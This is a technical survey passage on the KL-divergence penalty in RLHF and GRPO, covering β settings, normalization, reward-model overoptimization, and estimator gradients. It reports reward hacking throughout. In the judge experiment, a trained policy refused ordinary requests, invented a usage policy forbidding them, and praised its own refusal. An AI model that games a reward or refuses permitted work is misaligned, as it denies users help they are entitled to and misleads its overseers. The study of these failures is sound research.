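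How well that works in a long response depends on the value network. With λ = 0.95, a temporal-difference error at token 48 contributes 9% of its size to the advantage of token 1, and one at token 101 contributes 0.6%. Beyond that range, the value network must have learned which openings lead to large penalties. This is harder to learn under an adaptive controller, because every change in β changes the quantity the network must predict.

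A value network trained this way also has the penalty built into its predictions. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023), which reuses PPO's value network to guide text generation after training, lists this as a practical difficulty. Recovering a particular token's value from those predictions requires the coefficient, and the coefficient's final setting is often lost after adaptive training.

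### Clipping applies to the penalty too

PPO optimizes the reward and the penalty as a single sum. Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty is therefore subject to the importance ratio π/π_old, which corrects for the policy having changed since it produced the samples, and to the clip on that ratio. With the clip at 0.2, as in InstructGPT, a token stops receiving gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20% since sampling if its advantage is positive, or fallen by more than 20% if its advantage is negative. The clip thus limits how far the penalty can pull a token's probability back on each batch, however large β is.

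The log ratios are also slightly out of date during training, because PPO computes them when the policy samples a batch and keeps them fixed while training on it. Stiennon and colleagues passed over each batch four times, so the last pass still used log ratios computed before the first. Ouyang and colleagues made one pass, split into eight updates. The lag is short because each new batch gets new log ratios. Liu and colleagues note that when the penalty is a separate term in the loss, common implementations leave out both the importance ratio and the clip.

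### How normalization changes β

PPO code often rescales rewards or advantages to keep the size of updates steady. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a widely used training framework, rescales both. Rescaling can change the effective β, depending on whether the code does it before or after adding the penalty.

Rescaling the score before adding the penalty changes the penalty's relative strength. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) normalizes the score with a running mean and variance, clips it, and then adds the penalty. If the raw scores have a standard deviation of 2, a β of 0.05 acts like 0.10 on the raw scale. If the standard deviation later falls to 1, the penalty becomes half as strong relative to the raw scores, even though β hasn't changed. Once the score reaches the upper clipping limit, a better response gets no additional reward, but further divergence is still penalized at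 the same rate.

Dividing the per-token rewards after the penalty has been included doesn't change the relative weight of score and penalty, because it scales both equally. Common code also adds a constant. The optional function that Hugging Face documents subtracts the mean μ, divides by the standard deviation σ, and adds μ back, which is the same as dividing by σ and then adding μ(1 − 1/σ) to every token's reward.

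The added constant can matter. In a batch of 50-token responses that each score 1 at the end, with negligible penalties, the mean reward per token is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.14. The function therefore adds −0.12 to every token's reward and raises the final reward to about 7. Each extra token then lowers the total reward as much as 0.34 nats of divergence would at β = 0.05. A team using this option could see its responses get shorter and wrongly blame the KL penalty.

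Normalizing the advantages also preserves the ratio of score to penalty. TRL's PPO does this, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that the library describes it as important. But if every response in a batch gets the same score and the value network accounts for it, only the penalty makes the advantages vary between tokens. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels β, so coefficients of 0.05 and 0.0005 produce the same update. If the penalty is in the loss instead, it isn't divided, so normalizing the advantages changes the ratio.

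### Anthropic's coefficient of 0.001

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same kind of reward at Anthropic with a coefficient of 0.001, chosen after scanning over hyperparameters. At that coefficient, one unit of reward offsets 1,000 nats of divergence. The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1. Their scores are also log-odds, so a difference of 0.1 is equivalent to moving a 50% win rate to 52.5%. They thought the penalty had little effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

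Ouyang and colleagues' poor ratings at β = 0 seem to contradict this, but the two projects used reward models of different sizes, which could matter. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy, whereas Bai and colleagues used reward models of up to 52 billion parameters and found the larger ones harder to exploit. Similarly, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 helped with 70-billion-parameter reward models but not with smaller ones. Bai and colleagues report no comparison with a coefficient of zero, so their remark is a guess, though a reasonable one given how little the penalty subtracted from the reward.

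They also found that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL(π‖π_ref) during training, which helps to explain what β does. They explained this by considering a small change of size ε to the starting policy. That policy is not at a maximum of the reward, so the reward changes in proportion to ε. The divergence is at its minimum of zero there, so it grows with ε². The reward gained is therefore proportional to √KL. They concluded that the policy stays close to its starting point for most of RLHF.

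The straight line is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because a policy could change a great deal and remain on the line. If the scores of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimal policy for a given β has a mean score higher by s²/β and a KL divergence of s²/(2β²) from the reference model. The gain is therefore exactly s√(2 KL) at any distance.

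The relation also gives a rough idea of when a penalty begins to bind. If reward rises by a√KL, then reward minus penalty peaks at KL = (a/2β)². Take a slope of 0.5, chosen only for illustration:

| β | Used by | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Stiennon and colleagues | 25 |
| 0.02 | Ouyang and colleagues | 156 |
| 0.001 | Bai and colleagues | 62,500 |

With the smallest coefficient, training ends long before the penalty would stop the policy from diverging further. Bai and colleagues kept the learning rate at a hundredth of its pretraining value and capped responses at 128 tokens, which probably did more than β to limit the divergence.

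### Clamping, other penalties and no penalty under LoRA

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, compared several forms of the KL penalty on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They used AlpacaFarm, a framework that uses language models in place of human raters. To save memory, they trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, here about 0.2% of the parameter count.

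AlpacaFarm's own code clamps the penalty at zero, so a token that has become more likely than under the reference is penalized as usual, but one that has become less likely gets no bonus. In the three-token example, this removes the second token's 0.02 bonus. Clamping makes the estimate less noisy but too high on average. If the reference gives two tokens probability 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the true KL is 0.020 nats and the clamped average is 0.109, more than five times as much. The relative error is largest near the reference, so clamping mainly adds resistance to small changes.

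Sun and colleagues trained each version three times with β = 0.02 and measured how often simulated raters preferred its responses to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

| Penalty in the reward | Win rate after 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| log ratio (k1) | 46.7 |
| Half the squared log ratio (k2) | 47.1 |
| Clamped log ratio | 47.5 |
| None | 48.2 |
| k3 | 49.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8 |

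The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each of the two distributions is from their average. The model before reinforcement learning won 37.0% of comparisons. AlpacaFarm's released PPO model, trained with the clamped penalty and with all its weights updated, won 46.7%.

The penalty wasn't needed for a good win rate in this setup, even though the divergence without it was about six times that of the k1 run by step 180. Sun and colleagues suspect that LoRA itself restrains the model by leaving most weights frozen. They lacked the hardware to train the full model without a penalty, so it's unclear whether LoRA made the penalty unnecessary or whether none was needed with AlpacaFarm's reward model anyway.

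The ranking of the penalties is less certain. The evaluation used 805 instructions, so each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.8 points. The differences between versions are more reliable than that because all versions answered the same instructions, but the whole table spans only 3.1 points. The penalties also shared one β, although they differ in size. For a token that has become slightly more likely, the Jensen–Shannon penalty is about a quarter the size of k1. Its lead over k1 may therefore be partly due to a weaker penalty, but that can't explain why it also beat using no penalty.

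Win rates also didn't reflect some of the changes. When asked for biographies, the model trained without a KL penalty wrote 218 tokens on average, compared with 171 with the penalty and 121 before reinforcement learning. Of its factual claims, 38.4% were correct, compared with 39.4% with the penalty and 39.7% before reinforcement learning. Longer responses tended to win more often in these experiments, so some of the small advantage from dropping the penalty may be due to length.

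## Reward-model experiments: how much the penalty limits overoptimization

A larger β might produce a better policy than a weakly penalized run ever would, or it might only stop the policy at a point that the weakly penalized run passes through before getting worse. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred policies trained with a β of 0.01 to 0.02, but they compared finished runs, so their result fits either explanation. Telling the two apart requires measuring quality throughout training and comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, which takes more ratings than most teams can afford.

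### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human ratings by using a reward model in place of the raters. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, and used PPO to train a policy, usually of 1.2 billion parameters, to raise the proxy's score. The gold model also scored the policy's responses, but those scores were not used in training.

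The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Researchers call this overoptimization. Writing d for the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score, measured from its starting value, with

gold(d) = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. They found this form by trying several, and it can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d* = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b × d*. Relative to that peak, the curve has the same shape for every proxy: at x times the peak distance, the policy keeps x(1 − log x) of the peak gain.

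| KL, relative to the KL at the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |

If the fit holds, a team that misses the best KL by a factor of two loses less than a tenth of the gain. A team that misses it by a factor of four loses much more of the gain by stopping too late than by stopping too early.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments with β = 0. In a separate set, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size with several values of β. Larger coefficients made the KL level off sooner, but the gold score at any given KL did not depend on β. They compared the effect to early stopping, meaning that stopping an unpenalized run at the right time would yield an equally good policy.

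The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL compared with unpenalized runs, because a penalized policy gains most by collecting as much proxy reward as it can per nat of KL. The gold score at a given KL did not increase, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores.

This result is less firm than the rest of the paper. Gao and colleagues warned that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly used PPO's default settings. They later told a reader that they had not quantified the match with early stopping and had only seen the curves overlap in a plot. They also had no data at hand on whether a penalized policy and an early-stopped one resemble each other at the same KL. Two policies can have the same KL and average gold score but still differ in, say, how varied their responses are.

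Even in the runs at β = 0, PPO's limit on each step slowed the drift from the starting model. Gao and colleagues noted that this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

Even if the early-stopping account is right, tuning β and choosing when to stop differ in practice. One unpenalized run yields checkpoints across the range of KL, and a team can have people rate a few of them, whereas a search over β takes a full run for each value. However, if the penalty is strong enough to make the KL level off, nobody needs to watch the run. Neither method shows where the true reward peaks, because the proxy score keeps rising past that point.

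### What moves the peak

If β only selects a point on the curve, better results require changing the curve, which a larger proxy does. In the PPO runs, Gao and colleagues could keep the coefficient a the same across proxy sizes, while b fell as the proxy grew. This raises a/b and moves the peak to a higher KL. An increase in a/b from 2 to 2.5 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The size of the policy made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

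Retraining the reward model on fresh samples should also move the peak. Gao and colleagues modeled a run split into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances d add up. The gold score becomes d(a − b log d + b log k), so the peak is k times as far out and k times as high. With two rounds, the peak would come at four times the KL divergence. They expected the formula to fail once the rounds became short.

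*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* addresses how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. If gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

from M comparisons, where p is the chance that any given response is a candidate answer to the prompt. The K part is the √KL limit from the previous section. The M part comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM could answer the prompt at hand, and in this model the data carry no information about any other response. The most a policy can do is pick the best of those, and the largest of n normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log n) on average.

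The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by about 2.3 nats. In the paper's experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula.

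The KL values in that result, measured in nats, don't apply directly to an RLHF run. The experiments used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and a reweighting of reference samples by the formula for the optimal policy. Neither involves training a policy. Gao and colleagues had found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and they advised against comparing optimization methods by KL. A team that picks a KL target from best-of-n experiments will probably set it too low for PPO.

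The fitted curve extends to DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and found that the same formula fitted win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

### A language-model judge and an arithmetic puzzle

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with current models. OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was the gold judge, scoring responses from 0 to 9. The team fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on those scores as training judges. When the training judges scored without reasoning first, every policy eventually earned close to the top training score while its gold score collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised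 the peak gold score, much as larger proxies had in 2022.

To see whether a KL penalty would prevent this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO against their largest non-reasoning judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, at coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge found similar reward hacking at every value. According to the paper, the policies reached high training rewards when the coefficient was "larger than 0.01", but a stronger penalty should make high rewards harder to reach, so "larger" may be a slip for "smaller". The gold-judge result is the same on either reading.

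A large enough coefficient would prevent the hacking, since in the limit it prevents any change to the policy. None of the coefficients in the sweep, which went up to 0.1, was large enough in this setup. These values can't be compared directly with Ouyang and colleagues' 0.02, because GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group of responses and puts the KL estimate in the loss.

The same project also showed a weakness in using a model as the gold standard. When the training judge reasoned before scoring, the gold scores rose along with the training scores, but the best-scoring Llama policy was refusing ordinary requests, inventing a usage policy that forbade them, and praising its own refusal. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave such responses high scores. Gao and colleagues had also cautioned that their design leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. Similar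 gold scores for a penalized and an unpenalized run are therefore weaker evidence than similar human ratings would be.

An arithmetic task avoids that weakness because a program can check the answers. In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to combine N given numbers to make a target K, such as 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6. After supervised training, the model solved 43.5% of test puzzles of familiar types. They then ran PPO twice without a KL penalty, once with the program's score as the reward and once with a reward model trained on that score.

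Accuracy kept improving when the policy was trained on the true score, but with the reward model it improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. The fall came as the policy learned to produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Both policies were free to move away from the starting model, so the harm came from the reward model's errors at that distance rather than from the distance itself.

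Zhang and colleagues tried a KL penalty in the reward-model runs, but a strong penalty kept the policy from learning and a weaker one let performance drop. They replaced it with a restriction that limited the policy at each token to the reference model's most probable choices. The penalty's failure is roughly what the early-stopping account predicts. If β only sets how far the policy travels along one path, no value of β produces a policy better than the best checkpoint on that path.

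### Heavy-tailed errors

These experiments covered a limited range of coefficients and reward models, so they leave open whether some β would always be enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that no β is enough for some kinds of reward error. They treat the proxy reward as the sum of a true utility V and an error X, and consider how often X is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) as t grows.

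The proof constructs a policy that cheats rarely. Take all responses whose proxy reward exceeds some high threshold t, and raise their total probability to c/t. Leave the proportions among them, and among all other responses, as they were. The average reward rises by about c or more, since the policy earns at least t in a fraction c/t of cases. If q is the reference model's probability of exceeding t, the KL is approximately

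(c/t) × log[(c/t) / q]

With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises while the gain stays at c. And c can be as large as one likes. Here is the cost of gaining 10 units of reward with a threshold of 10,000, so that the policy cheats once in 1,000 responses:

| Chance that the reference exceeds t | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| t^(−3), a heavy tail | 0.02 |
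| e^(−t), an exponential tail | 10 |
| Normal with standard deviation 1 | 50,000 |

At β = 0.05, the heavy-tailed policy gains 10 units of reward with a penalty of 0.001. With a threshold of a million, the KL would be about 0.0003 nats. The policy almost always answers as the reference model would, so its average true utility hardly changes, provided utility isn't also heavy-tailed. In the formula for the optimal policy, the normalizing total Z(x) is infinite for every β, so training has no optimum to approach.

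Kwa and colleagues argue that a controller that holds the KL at a target doesn't solve the problem either, though here they rely on a toy model instead of a proof. A policy held at a fixed KL can still raise its proxy reward by making its rare hacks more extreme. The KL stays at the target because the policy's ordinary responses fall back towards the reference model's quality.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of utility have the opposite effect. Suppose utility V and error X are independent and normal, with variances v and w. Weighting responses by exp((V + X)/β) raises average utility by v/β and average error by w/β. Halving β doubles the gain in utility, although it also doubles the increase in error. Kwa and colleagues prove a more general version, in which utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. Such errors can't make the gold score peak and then fall, so in this case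 the penalty only limits the improvement.

The reward models measured so far fit neither case. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores were mostly close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the reference and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible text, so it can't rule out rare, very high scores, but heavy tails seem a poor explanation for the overoptimization reported in 2022.

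Kwa and colleagues think the errors there depended on utility, so that the responses a proxy most overrates tend to be bad. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that a proxy may learn from its training data that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues add that errors can depend on utility in this way even if they average zero at every level of quality. In their example, only mediocre responses have noisy scores, so the highest scores go mostly to mediocre responses whose scores are too high by chance.

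Errors that grow away from the training data are the best theoretical reason to keep a policy close. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the reward model's average error on the policy's responses by its root-mean-square error on its own training distribution, multiplied by

C = √(1 + χ²)

The chi-squared divergence χ² also measures the distance between the policy's responses and the training data. It averages the square of the probability ratio, whereas KL averages its logarithm. Suppose the reward model learned from the reference policy's responses, and training concentrates the policy on a subset of them without changing their proportions. Then C equals e^(KL/2), which is 10 at a KL of 4.6 nats and 100 at 9.2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the training error is 0.1, the bound reaches 1 at 4.6 nats. Beyond that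 it is uninformative, because the error can't exceed 1. The bound describes the worst case, and actual errors may grow far more slowly.

The comparison also helps explain why KL stays low when the policy cheats only rarely. In the heavy-tailed row of the table, the policy makes the overrated responses a billion times as likely. The KL is still only 0.02 nats, because one response in 1,000 is affected and the natural logarithm of a billion is about 21. C, which depends on the squared ratio, is about 1,000. Kwa and colleagues recommend making the reward bounded or light-tailed instead. They warn that this can introduce new errors where rare, extreme outcomes matter, as they do for an agent that trades stocks.

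### Evidence that a penalty can help

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found a use for the penalty in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, which trained Qwen3 models to make fewer factual errors. A 32-billion-parameter model compared each response with retrieved web pages, and the reward was 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. A model could exploit this reward by writing very little, since a short, vague answer contains nothing to contradict. Chen and colleagues included a KL penalty to preserve the probability of the reference model's correct answers, with β = 0.001 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for a 4-billion-parameter one. In long responses, the trained models made far fewer false claims than before and nearly as many correct ones.

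Training in those runs also stopped if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so their success doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. An experiment could refute the early-stopping account only by comparing policies trained with different coefficients and finding a difference at equal KL.

A KL penalty can be expected to help when the reward is 0 or 1, because only the penalty favors the reference model's proportions among the responses that pass the check. Without it, a policy can end up producing only hacks. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) develops this point and tests it in a small setting where the check accepts some hacks along with correct answers. In one condition, training already pushed the share of hacks among accepted answers about 10 percentage points below the reference model's. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 brought that share back to the reference model's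 level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In another condition, training raised the share of hacks by 66 points, so the reference model's mixture would have been much better. Whether a strong penalty helps thus depends on whether the reference model hacks less than the trained policy would.

With learned rewards, the evidence mostly suggests that a KL penalty limits overoptimization but also hinders learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares several coefficients on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model. Larger coefficients kept the policy at a lower KL but also reduced exploration. The best peak gold score came from a different method, which suppresses only updates for which the reward model seems unreliable. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages every departure from the reference model, including those that improve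 the responses. Where the reward is the model's own confidence in its answers, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that a β of 0.005 slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) think dropping the penalty is risky with reward models and language-model judges, but they would replace it with gradient regularization. They argue that hacked responses tend to lie on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the policy greatly changes the score. One run trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had the correct answers. The policy gradient grew sharply just as true accuracy collapsed.

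Ackermann and colleagues penalize the squared size of that gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions without tying the policy to its starting point. They found that this method beat a KL penalty in RLHF and on mathematics, with both rule-based rewards and a judge. Their theory assumes continuous actions and a smoothly changing reward, neither of which holds for text, and it doesn't rule out flat regions where the proxy is wrong. The support for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

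## GRPO: the k3 estimator placed in the loss

In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek took the KL penalty out of the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions with an objective that keeps the reward and the penalty apart. For each token, training maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − β (u − 1 − log u)

and averages the result over the tokens of the response. A is the response's advantage, ρ is the ratio π/π_old, and ε is the width of the clip. In the penalty, u is π_ref/π for the sampled token, and u − 1 − log u is the estimator called k3. The optimizer differentiates this penalty directly, whereas PPO treats its penalty as a fixed number inside the reward.

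*DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the company's later reasoning models, kept k3 in the loss but set β to 0.001 for R1-Zero, which had no prior supervised fine-tuning, and for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. It also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Open-instruct's fixed coefficient of 0.05 likewise multiplies a term in the loss. Averaging over tokens shrinks the advantage and the penalty equally, so β still sets the weight of divergence relative to one standard deviation of reward.

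### Why DeepSeek moved the penalty

*DeepSeekMath* briefly explains that leaving the penalty out of the reward avoids complicating the advantage. GRPO has no value network to estimate a separate advantage for each token, so every token in a response gets that response's standardized score. A penalty in the reward would have to be summed over the response and standardized along with the score.

Putting the KL penalty in the reward can go badly wrong. Suppose all 16 responses to an easy prompt are correct. Without a penalty, the prompt contributes nothing to the update, because the rewards are equal. With the penalty in the reward, the net rewards differ only through their KL estimates, so standardizing them cancels β, as it can in PPO. The advantages are then as large as on a prompt where half the responses are wrong.

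In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a more general case against putting the penalty in the reward. They show that with 0/1 rewards, GRPO's standardization makes the average update increase 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1−p)), so GRPO magnifies the reward signal on very easy and very hard prompts. It would also magnify a penalty inside the reward, so they conclude that the penalty should be added only after standardization.

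Their derivation also shows that, for a single prompt, the average update with the penalty in the reward is the gradient of the ordinary objective (success rate minus β times KL) divided by the standard deviation of the net reward. The update's direction is therefore right, and only its size is wrong. But all responses have the same net reward at the optimum, so the divisor approaches zero as the policy gets there, and GRPO keeps rescaling ever smaller differences to full size. This may partly explain why this configuration collapsed on all three model sizes that Yao and colleagues trained.

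*DeepSeek-R1* gives a second reason for moving the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. A penalty in the reward is proportional to the total KL of a response, so it may discourage long responses, and DeepSeek wanted its models to reason at length. For example, if the policy diverges by an average of 0.05 nats per token, an extra 10,000 tokens of reasoning add 500 nats. At β = 0.001, that reduces the reward by 0.5, which is half the reward for a correct answer.

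### Measuring KL with k1, k2 and k3

The k3 formula comes from a blog post on measurement. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, considers how to estimate a KL divergence from samples when the sum over all possible outcomes is too expensive. He mentions that in reinforcement learning the KL is often just a diagnostic, a number to watch during training. He compares three formulas for a response sampled from π:

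- k1 = −log u
- k2 = ½ (log u)²
- k3 = u − 1 − log u

k1 is the log ratio from the definition of KL, so its average is exactly right. It is noisy, though, and it is negative whenever the policy samples something that the reference considers more likely. A true KL is never negative.

k2 is never negative and usually much less noisy, because every sample indicates how far apart the two probabilities are, whichever is larger. Its average differs from the KL, but only slightly when the two distributions are close.

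k3 starts from k1 and adds u − 1. The average of u over the policy's samples is the sum of π × π_ref/π, which is just the sum of π_ref, or 1. Adding u − 1 therefore leaves the average of k1 unchanged. It does cancel some of the noise, because u is small when k1 is large. Statisticians call such an addition a control variate. The result is never negative, since log u is never greater than u − 1.

Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. On average, k2 was 0.2% too high. With a true KL of 0.5, the ratios were 2 for k1, 1.73 for k2 and 1.7 for k3, and k2 was 25% too high on average. He concluded that k3 appeared to be "a strictly better estimator".

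The earlier two-response example gives a similar ranking. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy chooses B 45% of the time, up from 10% under the reference, and the true KL is 0.41 nats:

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the policy samples B | 1.51 | 1.13 | 0.73 |
| When the policy samples A | −0.49 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Mean | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

k3 loses its advantage when the policy has nearly stopped producing something that the reference still produces. Liu and colleagues warn that its variance can then be infinite. Suppose the reference gives one token a probability of 1% and training has cut it to one in a million, with the other tokens keeping their relative proportions. The true KL is 0.010 nats. On the rare token, u is 10,000 and k3 is about 9,990, while k1 is only −9.2. The standard deviation of k3 is therefore 10 nats, more than a thousand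 times that of k1.

The rare token will probably never appear in 10,000 samples. Without it, k3 will average 0.00005, about 200 times too low, while k1 will average 0.010, which is correct. A low, steady k3 average can therefore hide that the policy has dropped some of the reference's behavior.

More computation allows a more accurate measurement. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so summing over the vocabulary gives the exact KL at a given position. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, published in 2024, used this method to measure how far its policies had moved. It sampled responses to 256 prompts, or 32 for its XL model to save computation, and summed the exact KL over all positions in each response.

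Rao–Blackwellization replaces a sampled quantity with its exact conditional average, which never increases the variance. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), by Amini and colleagues, introduces an estimator that does this. In the rare-token example, it would give the true value of 0.010 every time. The estimate for a whole response is still somewhat noisy, because the KL at each position depends on which tokens the policy has sampled so far. The method also needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, whereas k1, k2 and k3 need only the sampled token's probability from each model.

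All three sampled formulas also depend on which policy generated the tokens. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy being scored. On other tokens it's still never negative, but it estimates neither the reverse nor the forward KL. The derivations below assume samples from the current policy, which was true in *DeepSeekMath* because it made a single update on each batch.

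### Why an accurate estimate can have the wrong gradient

An optimizer uses the gradient of the penalty, and a formula with the right average can have the wrong gradient. The average of an estimate k over the policy's samples is the sum of π(y) k(y) over all responses. The policy appears twice in that sum, once in the sampling probabilities and once inside the formula for k. The product rule therefore gives two parts:

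∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

The first part comes from the formula, and the second from the change in how often the policy samples each response. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that putting an estimate in the loss keeps only the first part, because automatic differentiation, which training software uses to compute gradients, takes the sampled responses as given. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) add in *A Comedy of Estimators* that putting the estimate in the reward keeps only the second part, because the policy gradient multiplies ∇log π by a number it treats as constant.

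One identity does most of the remaining work. The policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π over its own samples is zero:

E[∇log π] = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0

Differentiating k1 = log π − log π_ref gives ∇log π, since the reference is frozen. Its expectation under π is zero, so k1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. The gradient of the reverse KL is therefore just the second part, E[log(π/π_ref) ∇log π], so putting k1 in the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019, gives the correct gradient.

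Differentiating k2, ½ (log(π/π_ref))², gives log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, which is what k1 gives in the reward. So k2 in the loss also has the gradient of the reverse KL, although k2 is a biased estimator of the KL's value. Liu and colleagues recommend using either k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss.

**k3 in the loss.** Differentiating u − 1 − log u gives (1 − u) ∇log π. The 1 drops out by the identity. What remains is

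−E[u ∇log π] = −Σ π_ref ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

That is the gradient of the forward KL, because the factor u turns an average over the policy's samples into an average over the reference model's.

When k3 is used in the reward, the policy gradient multiplies u − 1 − log u by ∇log π. In expectation, the −log u term gives the reverse-KL gradient, and the u term, E[u ∇log π], gives the forward-KL gradient with its sign flipped, so the result is ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

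These results can be checked in the two-response example. A model turns a raw score for each response, called a logit, into a probability. Raising B's logit slightly increases log π(B) at a rate of 0.55 and decreases log π(A) at a rate of 0.45. If a configuration multiplies ∇log π by c_B when the policy samples B and by c_A when it samples A, the average gradient on B's logit is 0.45 × 0.55 × (c_B − c_A):

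| Configuration | c_B | c_A | Gradient on B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 1.51 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| k2 in the loss | 1.51 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.78 | −0.64 | 0.35 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A positive number means the penalty lowers B's probability towards the reference's 10%. The reward pushes the other way with a gradient of 0.25. At β = 0.5, the correct penalty gradient of 0.50 is scaled to 0.25 and balances the reward exactly, as it should at the optimum. With k3 in the loss, the penalty contributes only 0.18, so B's probability would keep rising.

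Shah and colleagues checked their theory on a small model of binary sequences, for which they could calculate the true gradient. They compared k1 and k3, each placed in the reward and in the loss. Only k1 in the reward gave an unbiased gradient estimate, and k3 in the reward had the largest bias.

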